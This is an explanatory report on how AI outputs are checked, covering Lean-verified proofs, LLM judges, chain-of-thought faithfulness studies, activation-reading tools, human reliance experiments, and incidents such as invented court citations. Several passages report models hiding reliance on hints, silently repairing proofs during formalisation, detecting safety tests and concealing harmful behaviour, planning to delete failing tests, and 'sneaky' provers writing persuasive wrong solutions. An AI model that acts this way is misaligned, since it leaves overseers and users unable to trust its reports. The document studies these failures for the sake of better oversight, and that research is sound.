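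The statement is much harder to judge when it depends on long chains of definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. It described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. After a group of physicists released the Lean code, Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence unless further results accompany it. Woit is a fierce critic of the announcement, but his objection would hold even if the proof has no errors. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he adds that the physicists' assessments mainly checked whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims. That check cannot show whether the claims answer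 the prize question.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original proof was right.

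When a model translates a written proof into Lean, it revises the code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks only whether the code proves the theorem, so a revision that silently repairs a mistake in the written proof passes just as well as a faithful translation. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation cannot pass, so the process favours an unfaithful one.

The mathematicians found the same thing in OpenAI's best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem published in September 2026. The problem, also one of the Millennium problems, concerns the equations of fluid flow. To bound one quantity, the written proof uses four more derivatives of a function than appear in the result, while the Lean code uses five. For another estimate, the two differ in both the bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong,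 but they conclude that the Lean code doesn't verify it, so it needs the same expert review as any other proof.

Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean code, provided the formal statement is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another proof has no formal guarantee for it.

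Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This would rule out a procedure guaranteed to translate every proof correctly, but it wouldn't prevent people or models from translating most ordinary proofs correctly.

Results so far have been mixed but are improving quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a May 2026 paper from Meta that claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks but was full of errors. By November, independent experts were satisfied with several formalisations by the start-up Axiom Math. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that fills tens of thousands of pages, the company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Formal checking can therefore expose mistakes that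 human reviewers missed, as well as models' mistakes.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems and that each result took about three hours of computation on average. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. (Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third, perhaps because it counts the results differently.)

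The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published in late November, cites a *Scientific American* report that outside experts had detected it.

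Independent checking has covered only a small part of the collection. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.

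These also take a lot of effort to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research problems, had already acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. For Navier–Stokes, by contrast, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model needed about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it. If formalising a proof continues to take that little time compared with finding one, it will often make sense to formalise a result before asking an expert to spend weeks on it. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told reporters that OpenAI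 should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The false-acceptance formula shows why this matters. Suppose each of the 372 families answers one of the 4,000 problems, and OpenAI's selection let through 1% of the failed attempts. About 37 of the families, or one in ten, would then be wrong. The real rate of false acceptance is unknown. A Lean proof removes most of this risk for the results that have one, but for the others, readers need to know how many attempts OpenAI selected from.

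A proof checked in Lean can still be of little interest, because Lean doesn't check whether a result is new or important. Experts have to judge that, and Buzzard's figure of seven out of 30 suggests that it will take up much of their time.

### When another model is the judge

Most tasks have neither tests nor formal statements, so developers often ask a second model to judge the answers. How often the judge accepts wrong answers depends on which model wrote them. In the following invented example, two models and a judge are each right on 80% of the questions, and the judge accepts an answer if it matches its own.

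| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and judge both right | 70% | 62% |
| Only the judge right | 10% | 18% |
| Only the model right | 10% | 18% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 10% | 2% |
| Score that the judge awards | 80% | 64% |
| Share of the model's wrong answers that the judge accepts | 50% | 10% |

Models A and B are both right 80% of the time, but the judge gives A a much higher score because it shares more mistakes with A than with B. The same judge is more useful for checking B's answers. The answers it accepts from B are right 97% of the time, while those it accepts from A are right 87.5% of the time, only a modest improvement on 80%.

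Goel and colleagues studied this bias in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, graded about 8,700 answers from each of nearly 40 models. Kim, Garg and colleagues similarly found that judges often gave extra credit to weaker models from the same company as the judge. A company that chooses between two models by a single judge's scores may therefore pick the one more similar to the judge. Asking the same judge several times is unlikely to help, since *State-dependent error correlations* found that repeated samples from one model make almost the same errors when they approve or reject work.

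A judge can add more if it has something the answering model lacked, such as the source document or the ability to run code. The agents in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro could run the tests and look through each project. They classed 200 tasks as broken, while the engineers classed 249, but where the agents flagged a kind of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The agents may have missed some faults, or the engineers may have been too strict, and the audit has no third standard to settle this.

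The form of the judgement also matters. The mathematician writing for Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts, and the model called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". A reader can do little with that verdict without knowing how often the model also rejects correct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues instead asked a model to point out where OpenAI's Lean code differs from its written proof. In about three minutes it named an equation in the paper and the corresponding lines of code, which the mathematicians could then compare. Specific objections like this can be useful even if many of them are wrong. If the model had reported no differences, the mathematicians would have had to compare both proofs in full to confirm that.

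## Studies of explanations and of people checking outputs

Most outputs come without a test suite or a formal proof, so a person has to judge them, often with the help of the model's own explanation. That explanation can be wrong about how the model reached its answer, and it can fail to help the person notice a wrong answer. Researchers study the first problem by changing a model's input and checking whether its written reasoning mentions the change. They study the second by showing people answers with different kinds of explanation and counting how many wrong answers people accept.

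### Hints that change the answer

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether it is faithful, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the professor. If the question is about chemistry and the chain of thought gives only chemical reasons for C, it has left out something the answer depended on. The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers for which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

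Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with six kinds of hints on questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the acknowledgement rates only modestly before they levelled off. When such training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

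Young then tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions from the same two collections, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Young measured in two ways whether the models acknowledged the hints. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, any text containing a typical phrase, such as "the professor said", counted as acknowledgement, and a panel of three other models judged the remaining texts.

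| Hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged (Claude as judge) | Acknowledged (phrases, then panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| A tag in the question contains an answer key | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |
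| All five | 10,276 | 70% | 83% |

The results for the professor depend heavily on the definition. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half of the cases the judge did not classify their reasoning as relying on the professor's opinion. In those cases, a reader would know about the hint but could still underestimate its effect.

By the judge's count, faithfulness rates ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the gap. Faithfulness rates therefore can't be compared across studies unless the studies use the same hints and judge.

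Some switches may also have been accidental, since a model's answers can vary even without a hint. A sixth kind of hint, which only moved the target answer to first place, changed 186 of almost 6,000 answers. If accidental switches were that common with every hint, they would hardly affect the figures for the professor, but they could make up 186 of the 650 switches in the first row. The acknowledgement rate among the other 464 would then be about 50% instead of 36%.

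The faithfulness rate also doesn't measure how often hints change a model's answers. Hints changed 45% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which acknowledged the hint in 68% of those cases. They changed 22% of the answers from Seed-1.6-Flash, which acknowledged the hint in 40% of those cases. For both models, about 14% of the hinted questions ended in a changed answer with no acknowledgement.

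Users often see the final answer but not the chain of thought. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select one answer, not to list what had influenced them. Under either explanation, a customer whose provider hides the chain of thought will seldom learn about the hint.

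### Omissions and unused reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. Any short text has to simplify a calculation spread over billions of numbers, so a chain of thought can leave something out without being false. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other tests. Hints that a chain of thought never mentioned could still influence the answer through its reasoning, for example by changing which facts the model considered. Models also mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings, when they had a larger computing budget.

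An auditor can improve the chance of seeing the hint mentioned by repeating the request. If a model mentions the hint in 25% of its answers, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight answers will mention it, compared with a 25% chance for a user who gets only one answer.

Models also give misleading reasons for ordinary questions that contain no planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to standard test questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the question names the rivers in the opposite order. If it supports each answer with a different argument, at least one of the arguments was probably not the real reason. This is a form of metamorphic testing, so the tester doesn't need to know which river is longer. Reasoning models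 were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

Researchers can also test whether a model uses what it has written. For example, they might change a subtotal from 340 to 430 while a model is adding up an invoice, then let the model continue. If the final total doesn't change, the model may not have used the written subtotal, or it may have corrected the error without writing the correction down. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) applied this kind of test and found that the role of the written steps depends on how difficult the task is. A chain of thought that a developer finds informative on hard problems may therefore have little effect on the model's answers to easy ones.

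An incomplete chain of thought can be good enough for a developer who only wants to catch misconduct. If a model writes that it plans to delete the failing tests, a monitoring program can stop it even if the text omits much of the calculation behind the plan. But this works only if models keep writing down such plans. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

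### Reading a model's activations

Developers who have a model's weights can look for reasons that never appear in its output. For every token, a language model has a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates layer by layer. It calculates the scores for the next token from the last layer's activation. The activations in the middle layers don't correspond to words in any obvious way.

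In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a tool for reading them, the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change to an activation in layer ℓ would affect the final activations at the same position and at all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer:

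J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation in layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at position t′. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual last step, which turns a final activation into scores for words. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to use, immediately or later. Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to talk about a concept from the concept's effect in one particular sentence.

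The list can reveal judgements that are missing from the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a program with a bug or search results that contained hidden instructions, the lens showed that it had detected the problem. In a model trained to write malicious code, the words "secretly" and "trick" appeared. During some safety tests, the lists contained "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had detected the test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. The main advantage over reading a chain of thought is that developers can remove a suspected reason and see whether the output changes.

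Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. In its basic form it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists for the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic says in a summary of the work that the representations visible through the lens are not involved in recalling simple facts or using correct grammar. The lens may therefore show little about why a model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital.

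A list of words associated with a model's activations does little to help users check whether an answer is right. Users and companies that rent a model normally can't see its activations, and the words don't show whether the answer is true. A developer could warn users when the word "bug" appears in the list, but would first have to measure how often it appears for sound programs and how often it fails to appear for faulty ones.

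### Explanations that make checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI's answer only if it lets them check that answer. It doesn't have to be faithful to how the AI reached the answer. In the paper's example, someone has to decide whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the AI says yes and highlights a path, the person can follow it in seconds, however the AI found it. If the highlighted path turns out to be blocked, the person still doesn't know the answer, because another path may exist. If the AI says no, there is no path to show, and the person has to search the whole maze.

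Most explanations in earlier experiments instead listed the factors that had most influenced the AI, such as income and previous late payments in a loan decision. Even an accurate list doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. It may reassure people who agree with the factors, and even those who disagree may find an excuse for the AI.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies to see when a person working with an AI did better than either alone. In five of them, the explanation made it possible to check the AI's answer, and all five teams outperformed both the person and the AI. Only three of the other 24 teams did, and in those three cases people did so even when they saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. This pattern comes from a review rather than an experiment that varied how easy the answers were to check. Fok and Weld also decided for themselves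 which explanations made checking possible, and those five teams worked on different tasks from most of the others.

Their argument concerns individual decisions. They accept that a faithful account of the process can help a developer debug a system or predict whether it will work elsewhere.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Language models routinely add reasons to their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these reasons affected 308 US adults. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half of them were right. Some responses contained only an answer, and others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources or both. Participants could open the links but were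 asked not to search the internet, and they never learned whether an answer was right.

| What participants saw | Participants right when Theta was right | Participants right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 32% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people accept Theta's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Participants who had sources still followed Theta's wrong answers more than two thirds of the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so these rates would probably be lower for easier questions.

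The best presentation depends on how accurate the model is. If people reacted in the same way to models of other accuracies, adding an explanation to sources would lead to more right decisions once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would be right 74% of the time with an explanation and sources, 72% with an explanation alone, 69% with sources alone and 63% with only the answer. Someone who copied every answer from that model would do better than any of these groups. The reason to have people check such a model is to catch its few errors, and explanations made those harder to notice.

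When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may reflect more careful participants or easier questions. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. The click rate in the main experiment was 26%, compared with 64% in a preliminary study in which 16 people worked with ChatGPT and described their thoughts aloud, so people may check more when someone is watching. The links in the main experiment were real and mostly accurate, and invented or irrelevant ones might make a wrong answer more convincing.

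Contradictions can also help readers notice errors. In one wrong answer, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so some of the difference may come from the particular questions.

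Nine of the 16 participants in the preliminary study thought at least some of ChatGPT's responses explained how it had reached its answers, particularly responses that gave sources or step-by-step working. Others who knew more about language models strongly disagreed. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues warn that without access to the model's internals, users cannot judge whether an explanation faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. So even if someone checks every step of an answer and is right to accept it, they may be wrong to conclude that the model used those steps to reach it.

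### Confidence in words and in numbers

A model often has some information about its own errors that its readers don't get. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Some judged GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions, and others judged GPT-4o mini on trivia. Participants saw the model's explanation but not the probability it had assigned to its answer.

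The researchers then measured how often a right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The rate was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities, but only 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest kind contained only the answer and the statement of confidence. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with the long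 explanations and 0.57 with the shortest kind, a difference small enough to be chance.

The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of making it do so, Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. The researchers simulated this effect using existing ratings and did not run a new trial with matched wording.

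The participants' own answers did not become more accurate. They had little specialist knowledge, and when they rejected a model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can find a better one, leave the question open or ask somebody else.

These models are old, and current ones would get many more of the questions right. Companies can't always obtain probabilities from newer models, and even when they can, the probabilities may not represent the model's confidence in a long answer.

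### Experts and members of the public

Specialist knowledge should help people find a language model's errors, but they may also need to know how such models fail. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) examined how researchers check a model's answers to questions about scholarly papers. The researchers deliberately tested the model. One looked up whether the information came from the main text or a figure, then checked that the model had referred to the right section. But the experts overlooked a problem with citations. The paper suggests that they didn't know how often language models invent references, and that looking up bibliographic details would have taken too long in a time-limited session. Most of the experts also preferred a model that admitted its limits to one that attempted an unreliable answer.

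*DeepFact* (2026) measured how well PhD-level specialists check claims in long AI-written research reports. Among the claims to be checked, the researchers hid some whose correctness they already knew. They made some of these by inserting the kinds of errors that models make into real sentences from such reports, and the rest were claims they had confirmed were supported by a cited source. Afterward, the specialists saw the hidden claims and agreed with the researchers' labels. The study concludes that expert checking under this workload is unreliable.

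Organisations can use the same technique to estimate how many errors their reviewers miss. Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a report, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 30 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewer catches about 60% of them, so the report contained about 50 genuine errors and about 20 remain. If the planted errors are too obvious, the estimated catch rate will be too high.

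Members of the public may need different help. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several kinds of supporting information by giving each participant one kind to use when judging an AI's statements about popular science articles. The explanations written by a language model explicitly recommended a decision. The researchers expect professionals who know how such texts are organised to accept these explanations less readily, but they leave this for future work. They also suggest asking a model to argue both for and against a claim. Earlier research found that this can reduce excessive trust but does not eliminate it.

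None of these three studies gave experts and members of the public the same task, so they can't show how much expertise helps. A direct comparison would have to give both groups the same answers, with the same planted errors, and the same amount of time to check them. It could also include a third group that knows language models well but not the subject.

### Training models to write checkable answers

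If people can't reliably check an answer, one remedy is to train models to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They call a solution "legible" if a reader can spot any error in it, even if it doesn't describe how the model found the answer.

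Researchers first trained a model only to reach the right answers. It became more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several different ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training progressed.

The researchers then added a weaker model, the verifier, whose task was to judge whether a solution is right. Two conditions describe the ideal result. The stronger model, the prover, should always produce right solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier should reject every wrong solution that a similar model could write. Real models meet these conditions only approximately, so the researchers trained the two in rounds:

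1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful version gets a reward for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky version for wrong ones.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

The sneaky solutions keep the verifier from judging by style alone. In later rounds, they contained fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, such as a wrong translation of the problem into an equation. Meanwhile, training with a weaker model as the verifier led the helpful prover to write solutions that people could also check more accurately and quickly.

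This reduced accuracy, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as legible as the original model's and more often right, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid this loss by working out the answer in one text and proving it in another. The second text would be written for the reader and would not be presented as an account of the first.

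The method's success depends on the reward and on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier was one thousandth the size of the prover, measured by the computing used to train each. Training became unstable when the verifier was one tenth the prover's size, and the solutions were hard to read when the two were the same size. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for convincing a small verifier, it could learn to write persuasive solutions, more than 80% of which were wrong. Developers who reward a model for answers that users like run a similar risk if users can't tell which answers are right.

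The experiment had the advantage of right answers known in advance, and a school mathematics solution contains everything needed to check it. The finding that later sneaky solutions were harder for people to detect also comes from a pilot study with design flaws. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) looks beyond mathematics and proposes a measure of whether a model's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It finds that improving the justifications requires external information suited to the field. For example, a clearer paragraph about a drug's side effects won't help a patient much unless it includes evidence that the patient can look up. The paper also notes that several existing methods for making people less trusting reduce their reliance on wrong answers without making their judgement more accurate.

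### What each audience can use

The table compares four things that might accompany an output, for cases where the source is real and someone has measured how well the confidence figure predicts errors.

| Audience | Written rationale | Source | Confidence figure | Activation-level account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Look for contradictions and steps that are easy to check | Open it and find the relevant passage | Decide when to seek another opinion | Normally unavailable, and no proof that the answer is right |
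| Domain expert | Check the assumptions and each step | Judge its quality and whether it supports the claim | Check the most doubtful answers first | Seldom useful for judging a single answer |
| Developer | Test whether it omits planted hints | Measure how often sources support the claims | Set a threshold for abstaining | Find unstated reasons and test them by removing them |
| Auditor | Compare it with logs and with results for altered inputs | Confirm that the system actually retrieved it | Ask for the data behind it | Possible only with access to the model |
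| Affected person | Find factual mistakes to correct | Challenge a wrong or outdated record | Learn little about their own case | Normally unavailable |

An automatic checker can use a rationale only if it is in a form that the checker can process, such as a formal proof.

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for her income, citing her credit record and stating 85% confidence. A loan officer can recalculate her debt-to-income ratio from the record. The applicant may notice a mistake in the record, if the law or the bank lets her see it. The 85% may help the officer decide which refusals to review first, but it doesn't give the applicant anything to dispute.

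If an applicant suspects that her postcode influenced the decision, the developer can look for representations of the postcode in the model's activations, remove them and see whether the recommendation changes. More simply, an auditor can submit the same application 200 times with her postcode and 200 times with that of a wealthier district. If the model recommends refusal in 60% of the first set and 45% of the second, the postcode almost certainly affects its recommendations, even if none of the 400 rationales mentions it.

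## Reports from deployed systems, courts and regulators

In an experiment, the researchers usually know which answers are wrong. When people use a model in their daily work, an error goes on record only if somebody notices it, can confirm it and has a reason to report it. Who can do this depends on the kind of error and often on access to a database, a server or a bank's files.

### Three faults behind ordinary complaints

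In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints had become so frequent and persistent that it opened an investigation and found three separate faults, all in the software and servers that run the models.

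One was a routing fault that, from August 5, sent about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing.

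On August 25, Anthropic engineers introduced a wrong setting on some of the servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English answer, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error. A reader can recognise this kind of error without knowing the right answer. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

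The last fault was in the step that selects the most likely tokens before the software draws one. The models calculate probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two operations that should have picked the same token as most likely could then pick different ones, and the most likely token was sometimes left out of the draw. Anthropic had noticed this at a temperature of zero in December 2024 and added a workaround. On August 26, 2025, its engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been masking a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain models at certain batch sizes.

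A fault like this can produce a wrong answer even if the model gives the right one the highest probability. If a model gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 40%, and the software drops Canberra, the user reads "Sydney", even at a temperature of zero. Someone who sees only the output cannot distinguish this error from an unlucky draw or a mistake the model learned in training.

The fault was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Claude Opus 3 that were consistent with it. They never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. They then switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower. Anthropic declared the matter resolved in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 17, six weeks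 after the routing fault began.

### Why the tests missed them

Before changing its systems, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks and tries the change on a small group of users. These tests did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

An invented example shows how noise can hide a small rise in errors. Suppose a model gets 10% of requests wrong on the right server and 30% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 10.16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise, a tester would need about 550,000 requests from before the misrouting began and as many from after. If 16% are misrouted, the error rate rises to 13.2%, and about 1,600 requests from each period are enough. A test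 on separate servers would find nothing in either case, because only users' requests were misrouted. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

Only Anthropic's engineers could confirm the faults. They needed the history of recent changes, an example that reproduced the error and access to the conversations where it had occurred. The company's privacy rules restricted that access, especially to conversations users had not submitted as feedback, so a user who reported a bad answer gave the engineers evidence they might not otherwise have been allowed to read.

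The reports were also confusing, because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Business customers could in principle have found some of the evidence themselves by sending the same requests through Amazon and through Anthropic and comparing the results, because two of the three faults did not affect Claude on other companies' cloud platforms. The comparison would have needed many requests and would not have revealed the cause of any difference.

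### Invented cases in court

A false legal citation is much easier to confirm. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's request to dismiss the case. They said their own research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. Their reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations. The claimant's lawyers initially defended them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations.

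In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found they had acted in bad faith, and he punished them more for failing to check the citations and then defending them than for the original error. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision.

The other side and the judge could look the cases up and had reason to. The client lacked the training to do so and probably had no subscription to a legal database. The order to inform the client reflects this. The lawyers' own check failed because they asked ChatGPT, the source of the citations, for the text of the decisions, which could not show whether the decisions existed.

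Some errors in court documents cannot be found by checking a database. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), citing a Guardian report, describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother. The officer asked for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep and bring the highest sentence. Only the mother could say whether the statement expressed what she thought. The Court of Appeal said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

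People may also use a model's output without opening a chatbot. A senior crown prosecutor cited a precedent that did not exist to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". According to the Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

### What a count of cases leaves out

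Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, usually false citations, and a few in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. It listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal software, reported that the database had 2,184 by October 10, of which 1,492 were in the United States.

Other lists give different totals because they count different things. The barrister Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones. A month later, Bot Mutiny reported that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found at least 25 cases for 2026 alone by searching published judgments from England and Wales. In *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), Droit-inc reported 284 Canadian decisions by November 4, and that people representing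 themselves accounted for 83% of the decisions examined.

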